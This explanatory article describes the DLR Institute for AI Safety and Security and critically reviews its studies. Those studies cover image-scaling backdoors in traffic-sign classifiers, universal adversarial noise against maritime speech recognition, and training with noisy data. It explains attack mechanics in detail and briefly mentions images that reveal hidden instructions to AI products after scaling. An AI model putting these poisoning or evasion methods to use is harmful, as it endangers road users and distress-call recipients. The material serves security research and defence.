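# Research on the Security and Resilience of AI at the DLR Institute for AI Safety and Security

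## The institute, its security research and the records it leaves

The DLR Institute for AI Safety and Security is part of the German Aerospace Center (DLR), Germany's national centre for aeronautics and space research, which also works on energy, transport and security. Its two sites are in Sankt Augustin, near Bonn, and Ulm. Its German name is Institut für KI-Sicherheit, and *Sicherheit* means both safety (protection against accidental failure) and security (protection against deliberate attack). The institute studies both, mainly for AI in transport, energy and aerospace.

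DLR founded the institute in 2020, according to Schab's *Frank Köster appointed Professor of AI Safety and Security* (2026), and officially opened it on 22 November 2022. In its announcement of the opening, *Research for reliable and secure artificial intelligence* (2022), DLR assigned safety to the Ulm site, with up to 75 planned employees, and security to the Sankt Augustin site, with 45.

The founding director was Frank Köster, a computer scientist from DLR's Institute of Transportation Systems. He became a professor at Ruhr University Bochum in December 2025 under a joint appointment with DLR, and Schab still described him as the institute's founding director on 3 February 2026. DLR's introduction to the institute, *The Institute for AI Safety and Security*, now names Michael Felderer as acting director, so the change probably came later in 2026. According to DLR's *Head of Institute*,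 Felderer has also directed the DLR Institute of Software Technology since January 2023 and holds a chair at the University of Cologne.

A separate German body has almost the same name as the DLR institute. On 8 June 2026 the National Security Council decided to set up a national AI Safety and Security Institute to assess advanced AI models for the federal government. The new institute starts as a virtual institution that draws on the Federal Office for Information Security and the Federal Network Agency (Pralle, Frei and colleagues, 2026, *Germany Establishes an AI Safety and Security Institute*).

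### Departments and aims

Four scientific departments do the institute's research, and a fifth unit handles strategy, technology transfer and questions of social acceptance. Most of the security work comes from the Safety-Critical Data Infrastructures department, which Michael Karl heads in Sankt Augustin. DLR's *Safety-Critical Data Infrastructures* lists the department's research questions. They include how companies can exchange data and keep control over it, how to process sensitive data on someone else's computers without disclosing the content, how to detect and prevent manipulation of a database, and how data quality affects an AI system that uses the data.

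Hans-Martin Rieser's department in Ulm works on the computing systems that run AI. DLR's *Execution Environments & Innovative Computing Methods* explains that it does so because an AI model is only as secure as the whole system that runs it, from the hardware up. The department also studies quantum computers, both as a platform for AI and as a source of new attacks. AI Engineering develops design and test methods, and Algorithms & Hybrid Solutions develops safe and secure AI methods with attention to the people who use them.

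Research topics cut across these departments. DLR lists eight, and "Cybersecurity and Resilience for AI" is the one closest to attacks and defences. Under that heading, in DLR's *Cybersecurity and Resilience for AI*, the institute sets itself these aims:

- to build AI systems that recognise cyberattacks and other disruptions and keep running as stably as possible;
- to find ways of demonstrating that an AI system is secure;
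- to bring security into the design process from the start;
- to analyse "both intentional and unintentional manipulation" and derive protective measures from the analysis.

Two other DLR topics overlap with the institute's security research. *Safe AI-Methods* covers testing, robustness and the traceability of decisions throughout a system's life. *Safety-critical AI applications* adds attack-resistant hardware and post-quantum cryptography, which is encryption designed to withstand future quantum computers. All of these descriptions state aims without giving results.

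DLR calls the joint treatment of safety and security the institute's unique selling point. A car with a camera that reads traffic signs illustrates the case for it. Mud on a stop sign, or a sticker designed for the purpose, can make the system misread the sign, so that the car drives into the junction. Engineers guarding against either cause need sound training data, tests on disturbed images and a fallback for when the reading is wrong.

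The two problems still differ, because mud lands anywhere, while an attacker looks for the spot where a mark does the most harm and looks again when a defence appears. A system that copes well with random dirt may therefore fail against a well-placed sticker. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the taxonomy of attacks from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), covers deliberate attacks but not ordinary inaccuracy. Anyone who studies both, as the institute does, has to check which one a given test measured.

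### The basic concepts, with a traffic-sign camera

The software that processes the camera's pictures is a classifier, which gives each picture one label from a fixed set, such as "stop" or "speed limit 50". Developers train it on many pictures with known labels and then use it on new ones, and an attacker can interfere during either training or use.

Robustness is how well the classifier keeps giving correct outputs when something disturbs its inputs, by accident or on purpose. Resilience is the larger system's ability to keep working during a disturbance and to recover afterwards. A car that detects an implausible reading, slows down, relies on its map and returns to normal at the next clean sign is resilient, even though its classifier failed. For safety, which is a broader test, NIST's AI Risk Management Framework adopts the standard that a system should not endanger life, health, property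 or the environment under defined conditions.

**Evasion attacks** alter an input to a classifier that is already trained. If the classifier *f* assigns the label *f(x)* to the picture *x*, the attacker looks for a small change *δ* such that *f(x + δ)* ≠ *f(x)*. A person often would not notice the change. The change can also be a physical object. Vassilev and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers put black and white stickers on road signs, which made a classifier mislabel them. Normally the attacker computes a new *δ* for each picture, but a universal perturbation is a single *δ* that causes errors on many different pictures, so the attacker can prepare it once and reuse it. Evasion also works on speech recognisers, where *δ* is noise added to the sound.

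The difficulty of an attack depends on what the attacker knows. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows everything about the model, including its parameters, and can calculate which change to the picture will do the most damage. Researchers use this setting to test the worst case. In a black-box attack, the attacker uses only the model's inputs and outputs, submitting a picture, seeing the answer, changing the picture slightly and trying again. Some models also return a confidence score, which makes the search easier because the attacker can see whether a change helped before the label changes. Vassilev and colleagues report that recent methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries. An attacker can also train a substitute model, develop an attack against it and use that attack on the real target.

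**Data poisoning** happens during training, when an attacker adds or changes some of the data so that the finished model misbehaves. Crude poisoning makes the model worse overall, and developers usually notice the drop in accuracy.

A **backdoor** is harder to find. In the first published example, from 2017, the attacker put a small patch on some of the training images and changed their labels to a chosen class. For the camera, an attacker might paste a yellow square onto some pictures of stop signs and relabel them "speed limit 50". The classifier learns to connect the square, called the **trigger**, with that label. It still reads ordinary stop signs correctly, so testing it on ordinary pictures doesn't reveal the backdoor, but it reads a stop sign with a yellow square as a speed limit sign. The attacker needs access to the training data and, later, to a sign on the road.

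The relabelling makes this a dirty-label attack. Someone checking the training set may notice a stop sign labelled as a speed limit. A clean-label attack alters the images but leaves their labels unchanged. It typically needs more poisoned images, but Vassilev and colleagues consider it the more realistic threat because attackers often cannot control who labels the data.

Studies usually report the result as an attack success rate, the share of attacked inputs on which the attack has its intended effect. For example, an attacker might alter 100 stop signs, of which the classifier misreads 80, including 30 as "speed limit 50". The rate is 80% if any error counts, but 30% if the attacker wanted that speed limit. Rates from two studies are comparable only if both used the same criterion.

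The institute's work on shared data involves federated learning, in which several parties train one model together by exchanging model updates while each keeps its own data. For example, several carmakers could build a common sign classifier without handing over their pictures. However, a dishonest participant can poison the common model directly by sending manipulated updates.

Defences exist against all of these attacks, but none is complete. Developers can add attacked images with their correct labels to the training set, a method called adversarial training, or they can screen training data for suspicious samples. Adversarial training usually lowers accuracy on normal images, and screening works poorly when the attacker has poisoned only a few samples. Published defences have also often failed. Vassilev and colleagues mention one group of researchers who got past 13 of them with attacks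 adapted to each defence, so testing a defence only against standard attacks gives weak evidence that it works.

### What each kind of record can show

The institute's strongest evidence comes from the controlled experiments in its papers. The researchers choose a model and a data set, change one thing, such as the share of poisoned images, and measure the result. These experiments can show that an attack works under the stated conditions and how often, but not how often it would succeed against a commercial product with a different model and other checks.

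Software releases and system designs are the next kind of record. The institute has published, for example, a demonstrator for federated learning with its documentation. A release proves that the software exists, and other people can inspect and run it. A design document proves less because it only describes how the parts should fit together and which threats the designers considered. Neither is evidence that the system would withstand an attack unless someone has attacked it and recorded the result.

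Project pages and similar announcements show what the institute intends to do, what it thinks is worth doing, and with whom. DLR's job advertisement *Scientific employee (f/m/x)*, for example, describes a post starting on 1 May 2026. The successful applicant was to develop criteria for resilience, methods for "attack prevention, detection, mitigation and recovery", and a simulation and test environment for robots that can withstand cyberattacks. The advertisement shows that the AI Engineering department planned this work and had funding for a two-year contract, but not that the methods exist yet.

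### How much of the output concerns attacks

The institute's list in DLR's public publications database, *Einträge mit Themengebiet "Institut für KI-Sicherheit"*, had 204 entries on 10 April 2026, including papers, talks, student theses and software. The counts in the table are based only on the entries' titles. An entry counts as "protection" if its title names a means of guarding data, systems or people against attack, misuse or disclosure.

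| What the title names | Entries | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| An attack on an AI system | 5 | Image-scaling attack on traffic-sign classification; attack on speech recognition for maritime radio |
| A protection | 9 | Image encryption; access control for language-model queries; confidential satellite data |
| "Robust" or "robustness" | 4 | Noisy training data for image classifiers |
| Federated learning | 9 | Demonstrator software; comparison of frameworks |
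| "Quantum" | 21 | Quantum machine learning; quantum field theory |

Attacks and protections together make up 14 of the 204 entries, or about 7%. The count is rough because a paper may deal with attacks without mentioning them in its title, and because what counts as protection is debatable. Including two talks on recording the origin of data in an aircraft's digital twin (a computer model kept in step with the real aircraft) would raise the number of protection entries from nine to eleven. There are also fewer separate studies than entries. The five attack entries come from only two studies, the traffic-sign study and the maritime radio study, each of which also appears as a student work by Aliza Reif.

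Much of the remaining list has little to do with security. About twenty titles mention reservoir computing, a machine-learning technique that the institute's physicists use to predict chaotic systems, and two of those papers apply it to encryption. Ten are about hyperuniformity, a hidden kind of order in disordered materials. A sizeable group covers AI in aviation, including collision avoidance, air traffic control and how a regulator might certify a neural network. These papers are relevant to safety but hardly concern attackers.

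The security entries are also concentrated among a few authors. Michael Karl is a co-author of seven of the 14, and Reif is an author of six, including all five on attacks.

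## Experiments with manipulated training data

One of the institute's two published attack studies concerns poisoned training data. In *The Image Scaling Attack*, Reif, Stolz and colleagues hid backdoors in pictures of traffic signs by exploiting how software shrinks images. Two of the five researchers worked at Radboud University in Nijmegen and three at DLR. They presented the study at a security workshop in Venice in summer 2025.

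### How shrinking a picture reveals hidden content

An image classifier accepts pictures of one fixed size, so software has to shrink larger ones first. The simplest method, nearest-neighbour, copies single pixels at regular distances and ignores the rest. Shrinking a picture from 800 × 800 to 64 × 64 pixels, as in the study, uses 4,096 of its 640,000 pixels, or 0.64%. The positions of those pixels depend only on the two sizes, so they are the same for every picture.

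An attacker who knows which pixels the software keeps can paint a second picture onto those pixels alone. A person looking at the large picture still sees the original, at least if it isn't displayed too large. The software then discards the other 99.36% of the pixels and passes the hidden picture to the classifier. To hide a mark of 8 × 8 pixels in the small picture, the attacker has to alter only 64 pixels in the large one, or 0.01% of the total.

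The general attack is an optimisation problem. Let *S* be the picture that people should see, *T* the small picture that the classifier should receive, and *Δ* the change to *S*. The attacker looks for the *Δ* that minimises

‖*Δ*‖₂² subject to ‖scale(*S* + *Δ*) − *T*‖∞ ≤ *ε*.

The attacker wants the smallest total change (the sum of the squared pixel differences) that brings every pixel within *ε* of its target value after shrinking. The altered pixels must also stay within the permitted colour range. For the nearest-neighbour method, the attacker only has to overwrite the pixels that the software will read. Bilinear scaling, which blends neighbouring pixels, requires a separate calculation for each picture.

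Image-scaling attacks predate the DLR study. In *Seeing is Not Believing* (2019), Xiao and colleagues used them to mislead commercial image services, including those of Microsoft Azure and Baidu. In *Backdooring and Poisoning Neural Networks with Image-Scaling Attacks* (2020), Quiring and Rieck used them to conceal poisoned training data. Reif and colleagues applied this concealment to traffic signs and added a new clean-label version.

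### Three attacks on a traffic-sign classifier

The researchers used the German Traffic Sign Recognition Benchmark, a public collection of more than 50,000 pictures in 43 classes. They kept two of the 30 versions of each training picture and created variants by rotating, shearing, cropping and relighting them, which gave 108,828 training images. They enlarged each image to 800 × 800 pixels, hid the poison in some of them and shrank them all to 64 × 64.

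Their classifier was a convolutional network, the usual type for images, with eight convolutional layers. Trained on clean data, it correctly labelled 97.14% of 12,630 separate test pictures. Two well-known networks, ResNet50 and VGG19, reached 96.51% and 92.45% on the same task.

**The yellow trigger** is a dirty-label attack. The researchers hid a small yellow patch in training pictures of any class and changed the labels of those pictures to "speed limit 100". They randomly varied the patch's shape, size, shade and position so that the network would later respond to a real sticker in different light. After they poisoned 5% of the data, or about 5,400 pictures, the network classified 99.03% of test signs with a patch as "speed limit 100". Its accuracy on clean signs barely changed. Image scaling hides the patch but not the wrong labels, so anyone looking through the training pictures could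 still discover the attack.

**The class swap** needs neither a trigger nor changed labels. Every picture of a priority-road sign showed a give-way sign once it was shrunk, and vice versa. The labels matched the large pictures, but the network trained on the shrunken ones, so it learned the two signs the wrong way round. It then mistook 98.41% of priority-road signs for give-way signs, and 99.58% of give-way signs for priority-road signs. Any routine test would reveal the attack, because overall accuracy fell to 84.94% and accuracy on these two classes fell to almost zero. The attacker also has to control every training picture of both classes.

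The green trigger is the study's new clean-label attack. The researchers hid a green rectangle in some pictures of the target class and left the other classes unchanged. The network learned to associate the rectangle with that class and applied this association to other signs at test time. This attack is the hardest of the three to find by inspection because neither the large pictures nor their labels look wrong.

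The amount of poisoned data matters much more here. When the researchers poisoned 5% of the target class, only 22.85% of the signs with a green rectangle received the target label. This share rose to 79.26% with 10% poisoned and 93.46% with 30%. The target class made up 3.3% of the training data, so 30% of it is about 0.99% of the whole, or roughly 1,080 pictures.

| Attack | Poisoned pictures | Attack success rate | Accuracy on clean signs |
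|---|---|---|---|
| None (yellow patch shown to the clean network) | 0 | 3.31% | 97.14% |
| Yellow trigger | 5% of all | 99.03% | 97.08% |
| Yellow trigger | 70% of all | 99.92% | 92.32% |
| Class swap | All of two classes | 98.41% and 99.58% | 84.94% |
| Green trigger | 5% of one class | 22.85% | 96.47% |
| Green trigger | 10% of one class | 79.26% | 96.50% |
| Green trigger | 30% of one class | 93.46% | 95.66% |
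| Green trigger | 50% of one class | 99.81% | 97.03% |

For the two triggers, the success rate counts all test pictures with the trigger, including those that already belong to the target class, which is why the clean network scores 3.31%. Leaving those pictures out would hardly change a rate of 99%, but it would lower 22.85% to about 20%. The researchers give a single figure for each setting, without repeated runs. With the yellow trigger, accuracy on clean signs fell to 95.14% at 10% poisoning and rose to 96.28% at 20%, so differences of about a percentage point may be due to chance.

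The researchers never tested the yellow trigger below 5% of the data, and the green rectangle was probably easier to learn because it always had the same size, shade and position. The results therefore don't establish that the green trigger needs fewer poisoned pictures than the yellow one.

The new attack is better concealed, but the figures from Reif and colleagues give little support to their claim that their methods are stronger than those previously reported. They also used image scaling to hide two older backdoors: WaNet, which warps the picture slightly, and Blend, which lays a faint second picture over it. With 10% of the data poisoned, the yellow trigger succeeded in 99.75% of cases, compared with 96.09% for WaNet and 99.81% for Blend.

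They also call image scaling universally compatible with other backdoor and evasion attacks. The experiments cover only backdoors. For evasion, they argue that any small picture, whatever attack produced it, can be hidden in a larger one.

All the poisoning results come from one network that the researchers built themselves. *Evaluating Adversarial Attacks on Traffic Sign Classifiers beyond Standard Baselines* (2024) criticises research on test-time attacks for a related weakness. Many studies reuse the same two baseline networks, while others ignore them altogether, and both practices make fair comparison difficult.

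### Stickers on real signs

The attack would matter little on the road if only a computer-drawn patch could trigger it, so Reif and colleagues put coloured stickers on real traffic signs and photographed them. A detection model, YOLOv8s, found the sign in each photograph and cut it out, and the poisoned network then classified it. The hidden pixels were not used at this stage because the sticker was visible.

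The network read the signs as "speed limit 100" when they had a yellow sticker on them. Pink and green stickers had no effect on the network trained with the yellow trigger. The researchers write that the yellow sticker worked reliably in varying light and at different angles and distances. The green trigger was harder to reproduce because the sticker had to match the trained shade closely and sit in about the same place.

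The study doesn't give the number of signs or photographs used, or how often the sticker failed. Reif (2024), in *The Image Scaling Attack and Unveiling its Risks in Traffic Sign Classification*, the student report behind the study, shows example photographs but gives no counts either. The test therefore proves that a physical sticker can activate the backdoor, but no figures support the claim that it does so "reliably". Reif also mentions a driving simulation with robot cars but doesn't report its results.

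### Defences, tested and untested

The researchers tried one method of detecting the attack, frequency analysis, which breaks a picture down into regular patterns, from coarse to fine. Pixels altered at fixed distances form such a pattern and appear as irregularities in the picture's frequency spectrum. The irregularities were clear in pictures from the class swap and fainter in pictures with a small hidden trigger.

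A harmless picture showed similar irregularities after the researchers shrank it to half its size, and pictures at 64 × 64 pixels showed even stronger ones. Many pictures in a real collection have been resized, so false alarms could be common, but the study contains only example spectra and no detection or false-alarm rates.

The defender also knows which pixels the software will read, and can therefore check more precisely by calculating where the telltale peaks should appear. Reif attributes this idea to Quiring, Müller and Rieck, who observed in *On the Detection of Image-Scaling Attacks in Machine Learning* (2023) that effective prevention already existed but detection had received little rigorous study.

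Prevention is probably the better approach. *Adversarial Preprocessing* (Quiring, Klein and colleagues, 2020) presented a defence intended to stop every variant of the attack and tested it against attackers who adapted to it. Reif's report describes two methods from that work. One is to scale images with an algorithm that takes every pixel into account, such as area scaling, which averages whole blocks of pixels. The other is to repair the pixels that the software will read by filling them in from their neighbours.

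Averaging works because each pixel of the small picture is the average of many pixels of the large one, about 156 at the study's sizes. If the attacker changes one of them from black to white, a jump of 255 brightness levels, the average moves by only 1.6 levels. To move it further, the attacker must change many more pixels, and then people can see the manipulation.

Reif and colleagues tested neither method. They attacked only nearest-neighbour scaling because it let them poison a large data set quickly. In 2020 the major machine-learning frameworks Caffe, PyTorch and TensorFlow used bilinear scaling by default, so a developer who kept the default would not have used the method that Reif and colleagues attacked. They write that the attack can "theoretically be adapted to any other scaling algorithm", though with more computation. This claim seems too strong, since Reif's own report rates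 robust scaling as theoretically always successful.

Safer scaling would remove the yellow patch from the poisoned pictures but leave their false labels, which could still harm training. In *Rethinking Image-Scaling Attacks* (2021), Gao, Shumailov and Fawaz found that later defences easily block plain scaling attacks, but that most of them fail against an evasion attack aimed at the scaling step and the classifier together. Some products still scale images unsafely. *Weaponizing Image Scaling Against Production AI Systems* (2025), a talk at the security conference Black Hat Europe, described pictures that reveal hidden instructions to Google Gemini and other AI products once the software has shrunk them.

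### Flaws that nobody planted

Most flaws in training data are accidental. *Data Privacy and Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2022) lists careless crowd workers, noisy data collection and uneven data quality among the parties in federated learning as causes, with a deliberate attacker as the worst case. Two of the institute's papers study accidental flaws, and both conclude that some flawed images in the training data can be useful.

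Ramírez-Agudelo, Gorea and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Noisy Data in Improving CNN Robustness for Image Classification*, used CIFAR-10, a standard set of 60,000 tiny colour pictures in ten classes such as cat, ship and truck. They spoiled part of the training set in one of three ways:

- Gaussian noise shifts every pixel value by a small random amount.
- Salt-and-pepper noise turns randomly chosen pixels black or white.
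- Gaussian blur smears fine detail.

The researchers applied each kind of damage at three strengths and to shares of the training set from 0 to 100%. For each share, they trained a ResNet-18, a common 18-layer network, ten times and averaged the results. They tested the networks on clean pictures and on a test set with the same kind and strength of damage in every picture as in training.

Including a small share of noisy or blurred pictures in the training data made the network much more accurate on damaged test pictures. With the strongest salt-and-pepper noise, which affected 20% of the pixels, a network trained only on clean pictures classified about 25% of the damaged test pictures correctly. When 10 to 20% of its training pictures were noisy, it classified about 91% correctly. For the strongest blur, training on blurred pictures raised accuracy from about 20% to more than 80%. Training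 with Gaussian noise also helped, even when only 5% of the pictures were noisy, but the text gives no accuracy figures for it. Increasing the share of noisy pictures beyond about 10% brought little further improvement.

The loss of accuracy on clean pictures depended on the type of damage. Networks trained with salt-and-pepper noise still scored 91 to 92% on clean pictures. With the two stronger blurs, accuracy dropped by around 20% as the share of blurred training pictures grew. The paper's claim of minimal impact on clean data therefore holds for small shares of noise but not for every setting.

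*Pollution with Purpose* (2025), by Etzold, Kosack and colleagues, extends the same idea from classification to object detection, where a model must also locate the objects. The researchers trained a small detector, YOLO11n, on 2,055 photographs of people and ground vehicles, some of them with a horizontal blur that imitates motion. They measured its performance by mean average precision, a score from 0 to 1 that is higher when a model finds the right objects and draws tight boxes around them.

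The detector trained on clean photographs scored 0.92 on clean test photographs and 0.042 on the most blurred ones. When 80% of the training photographs had the strongest blur used in training, the score on the most blurred test photographs rose to 0.69, while the score on clean ones fell by less than 0.05. The test blur was stronger than any in the training data, so the improvement extended beyond the blur levels the detector was trained on. Training only on heavily blurred photographs lowered the score on clean ones by 0.813.

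Etzold and colleagues define robustness as *r* = 1 − (*P*<sub>clean</sub> − *P*<sub>blurred</sub>), where *P* is the precision score. The average *r* over eight strengths of blur rose from 0.405 to 0.939. The formula measures only the gap between the two scores, so a detector that scored 0.10 on both kinds of photograph would receive a perfect 1. The researchers recognise this and recommend reporting the precision scores alongside *r*.

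The researchers also argue more broadly that good training data should match the conditions of use, including the flaws. The EU's AI Act requires data for high-risk systems to be representative and, as far as possible, free of errors. These requirements can conflict for a camera on a moving vehicle, since representative data would include blurred pictures. The experiment supports the researchers' argument, but only for one detector and one artificial blur, and they say tests with real blur should follow. They also expect the method to make AI more "socially" robust, meaning better able to cope with changes in society, but the blur test provides no evidence of that.

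### Why resistance to noise is not resistance to attack

Both papers test only damage that, like mud on a sign, is not tailored to the model. An attacker can do far more harm with changes of the same size.

A simple classifier might multiply each of *n* input values by a weight of size *w*, positive or negative, and add up the results. If a disturbance shifts each input up or down at random by an amount *a*, most of the shifts cancel out, and the total typically moves by about *aw*√*n*. An attacker who knows the weights can choose each direction so that the shifts add up, which moves the total by *awn*. A CIFAR-10 picture has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 values, so the attacker moves the total about 55 times as far with shifts of the same size. Real networks are more complicated, but a good average result under random noise still doesn't rule out a rare, harmful combination of changes.

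Backdoors are even easier to miss with random tests. The poisoned traffic-sign network handled pink and green stickers correctly and failed only on yellow ones, so a tester who tried a few other colours would have called it robust.

The training data also differ in whether the manipulation was tied to a label. Ramírez-Agudelo and colleagues added noise to randomly chosen pictures and kept their correct labels, so the noise carried no information about the class, and the network learned to ignore it. In the traffic-sign study, the trigger always appeared with the same label, and the network learned to rely on it. This is why adding noise to 10% of the pictures could help one network, while adding a green rectangle to about 1% corrupted another. A network could also learn to rely on such a feature by accident, for example if all the blurred pictures in a collection showed the same sign.

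*Data Privacy and Trustworthy Machine Learning* uses a stricter definition, under which training is robust only if it has some immunity to poisoning. Neither of the institute's noise papers included a poisoning attack, and the traffic-sign study did not test noisy training images as a defence.

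## Experiments with manipulated inputs

In the institute's other attack study, *Black-Box Universal Adversarial Attack on Automatic Speech Recognition Systems*, Reif, Bonasera and colleagues (2025) looked for the kind of harmful noise that random tests miss, this time in speech. They developed a pattern of short noise bursts that makes software mishear messages people can still understand. This universal perturbation is used in a black-box attack that, unlike the traffic-sign backdoors, requires no access to the training data.

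### Software that listens to ships' radio

Crews of many nationalities share radio channels. To prevent misunderstandings, the International Maritime Organization (IMO) adopted the Standard Marine Communication Phrases in November 2001, a simplified maritime English with set wordings for emergencies and routine situations such as berthing. Officers in charge of a navigational watch on ships of 500 gross tonnage or more must be able to understand and use them.

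Standard phrasing also helps software. A distress call gives the ship's name, its position, the problem and the help needed in a predictable form. A speech recogniser can transcribe the call, and a language model can then sort the details into a table. Fraunhofer CML, a German maritime research centre, describes one such system in *marFM® and marFM® mobile* and offers it to rescue and traffic centres. The system supplements the radio, so an operator can still listen.

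In 2025, DLR ran its own one-year project on transcribing maritime radio. DLR's *Automatic Speech Recognition for Maritime Situational Awareness* warns that undetected manipulation could lead to collisions or unanswered distress calls.

The seriousness of a transcription error depends on which word is wrong. In *SeaAlert*, Atia, Aperstein and Apartsin (2026) added simulated radio noise to artificial emergency messages and transcribed them with Whisper, OpenAI's speech recogniser. In one transcript, the ship "MV Ocean Voyager" became "Motive Solution Voyager" and its call sign lost two digits, but its position and nine-digit radio identity number were correct. Rescuers using that transcript could still find and identify the ship, whereas a wrong digit in the position could have sent them to the wrong place.

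### How the search finds a harmful noise

Reif and colleagues measured errors by character and by word. The character error rate is the number of characters someone would have to insert, delete or replace to correct the transcript, divided by the number of characters in the correct text. The word error rate is the same ratio for words.

If a captain says "we are not sinking" and the software writes "we are now sinking", one of 18 characters is wrong, counting spaces, so the character error rate is 5.6%. One of the four words is wrong, so the word error rate is 25%. Neither rate reflects the reversal in meaning. Reif and colleagues count an attack as successful if the error rate exceeds 20%, and they report success for characters and words separately. The captain's message would count as a success only by the word error rate.

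They found the noise with an evolutionary search, which improves a set of candidates by selection and random variation:

1. The computer generates many random patterns of short noise bursts.
2. It adds each pattern to the same speech recordings, sends them to the recogniser and scores the pattern by the resulting transcripts.
3. It keeps the best patterns, splices pieces of them together to make new ones, and adds random bursts to some of these.
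4. It repeats the scoring and splicing for a fixed number of rounds and returns the best pattern.

The researchers chose bursts rather than a steady hiss because speech recognisers have trouble with short, sharp consonants such as *p*, *t* and *k*. The finished pattern lasts a few seconds and repeats until the message ends.

In *Adversarial Black-Box Attacks on Automatic Speech Recognition Systems Using Multi-Objective Evolutionary Optimization*, Khare, Aralikatte and Mani (2019) had already used an evolutionary search to find a separate noise pattern for each recording. That method doesn't suit live radio, because the attacker doesn't know the next message and has no time for thousands of queries. Reif and colleagues therefore scored each pattern on several recordings at once, to favour noise that works on any speech. The search still needs many queries, but the attacker makes them beforehand.

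The score also has to keep the noise quiet. For a pattern *δ* and training recordings *x*₁, *x*₂ and so on, it is

score(*δ*) = Σ [ CER(*xᵢ* + *δ*) − *λ* · max(0, *E*(*δ*) − *αE*(*xᵢ*)) ].

CER is the character error rate, and *E* is average energy, measured in frequency bands spaced roughly as human hearing separates pitches. The noise limit *α* sets how much energy the noise may have relative to the speech without penalty, and *λ* sets the penalty for exceeding that limit. At a limit of 0.3, a noise pattern's score drops once its energy exceeds 30% of the speech's energy. The limit is not a strict maximum, because a pattern that exceeds it can still score highest if the additional errors outweigh the penalty.

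The permitted noise is also not very quiet. If this energy measure behaves like ordinary sound power, limits of 0.3 and 0.5 allow noise about 5 and 3 decibels below the speech. The stronger of the two radio noises that Atia and colleagues simulated was 6 decibels below the speech.

### Results with two speech recognisers

Most of the experiments used LibriSpeech, a collection of English audiobook recordings, and Wav2Vec 2.0, a recogniser that is fast and accurate on clean speech. Without added noise, Wav2Vec 2.0 got 2.7% of characters and 7.1% of words wrong.

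| Noise limit | Average character errors | Average word errors | Best success rate, characters | Best success rate, words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No noise | 2.7% | 7.1% | – | – |
| 0.2 | 5.4% | 11.6% | 17.0% | 40.5% |
| 0.3 | 19.7% | 31.2% | 56.4% | 73.5% |
| 0.5 | 36.5% | 50.5% | 73.5% | 86.0% |
| 0.8 | 46.7% | 60.8% | 76.9% | 87.9% |
| 1.0 | 53.2% | 66.7% | 85.1% | 92.6% |

The researchers ran each experiment ten times. The error rates in the table are averages, but the success rates are the highest from any run, so a typical run would do worse. The paper's discussion puts success at over 80% of cases "on average", but the table has no average success rates to support this. Some recordings probably exceed the 20% threshold without any attack, since one misheard word in a four-word sentence is enough, and the researchers don't subtract these from the success rates.

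Character errors rise most between limits of 0.2 and 0.3, from 5.4% to 19.7%. An attacker who has to stay below that range achieves little.

As a control, the researchers tried ten random noise patterns, and the error rates stayed close to those for clean speech. They conclude that the search exploited weaknesses in the recogniser. This is plausible, but the control used the kind of noise the search starts with. The search then adds further bursts of varying strength, and the paper doesn't show that the random and evolved patterns were equally loud. Random bursts with the same energy as the finished pattern would have been a fairer comparison.

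A pattern evolved on a single recording also worked on others. At a limit of 0.5, such patterns caused an average character error rate of 27.2%, and the best one pushed the word error rate above 20% in 92.7% of cases. Using more recordings didn't consistently increase the errors. The average character error rate was 36.5% with ten recordings, 25.0% with 20 and 42.0% with 100. An attacker might therefore need only one suitable recording, but would have to find out which ones are suitable.

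The researchers also attacked the base version of Whisper, which made far fewer errors than Wav2Vec, though more than on clean speech. They show these results in charts without stating the averages. Whisper was harder to attack partly because small changes to the noise rarely affected its transcripts, so the search had little information for improving the noise. Whisper can also transcribe the same recording differently each time, so a noise pattern that scored well in one round could fail in the next.

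Noise evolved on Wav2Vec avoided this problem. On Whisper, it caused more errors on average than noise evolved on Whisper itself, although the latter produced the highest error rates. Noise evolved on Whisper was less effective on Wav2Vec. An attacker could therefore develop noise on a weaker model and use it against a stronger model without querying that model beforehand.

It is unclear how far this extends beyond the two models. According to *Beyond Waveform Robustness* (2026), attacks on speech often transfer poorly to black-box recognisers. Whisper's resistance to this search doesn't protect it from other universal attacks. In *Muting Whisper* (2024), Raina, Ma and colleagues designed one around the special markers in Whisper's vocabulary, such as the marker that ends a text.

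### Maritime messages and human listeners

Reif and colleagues found no suitable public collection of standard maritime phrases, so they generated 30 emergency messages and voiced them with a text-to-speech program. The messages were more alike in grammar and sound than the audiobook sentences were. Noise evolved on these messages caused more errors than the attack on audiobook speech, both for Whisper and especially for Wav2Vec.

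The researchers think this is because a universal pattern works better when the next message resembles those it evolved on. If so, the standard wording that helps crews and transcription software also helps the attacker. However, thirty messages is a small sample, and some of the similarity in sound may come from the text-to-speech program, since real crews have different accents, microphones and background noise.

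The researchers also added the noise to sound files by computer, and neither the paper nor its appendices report a radio test. DLR's list of the institute's publications showed no follow-up test by 10 April 2026. Physical transmission can weaken such attacks. *CommanderUAP* (Sun, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) reports that its universal noise succeeded in 64.6% of cases as a digital file and in 50.4% when played through loudspeakers.

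Radio adds a further obstacle because marine VHF uses frequency modulation, and a receiver tends to follow the stronger of two such signals instead of adding them together. Simple addition therefore models an attacker who can tamper with the sound before transmission or after reception better than one who transmits from a nearby boat.

The researchers expect the usual radio static to make the attack harder to notice. Static also causes errors of its own, which makes it harder to judge how many the attack caused. In experiments by Atia and colleagues, two levels of simulated radio noise without any attack gave Whisper average word error rates of 29.6% and 36.2%. Both exceed the 20% at which Reif and colleagues count an attack as successful.

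To check whether people could still understand the manipulated speech, Reif and colleagues asked 19 university students to listen to eight recordings. Two had a noise limit of 0.3, three of 0.5 and three of 0.8. The students rated how well they understood each recording and how much effort it took, then typed what they heard. Most understood the speech with little or no effort, and they made far fewer errors than Wav2Vec. Louder noise made the task somewhat harder.

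The noise was clearly audible, so anyone who knows what to listen for can notice the attack. The students could also replay the recordings, which an officer on a noisy bridge can't do with a live call. Because the researchers chose recordings that Wav2Vec had badly mistranscribed, the test shows that people can understand some speech that the software can't, but not how much better they are on average.

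### A detector that reads only the transcript

As a defence, the researchers also trained a small neural network to detect attacked recordings from their transcripts alone. The noise tends to produce strings of letters that aren't English words, which the network learns to recognise. Checking text takes less computation than analysing sound.

On new transcripts, the detector was right in 85.75% of cases. It caught 77.25% of attacked messages (recall), and 93.08% of its alarms were correct (precision).

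Reif and colleagues suggest that many of the missed transcripts contained few errors because the attack had failed. Missing these would do little harm, but the paper doesn't report how many there were.

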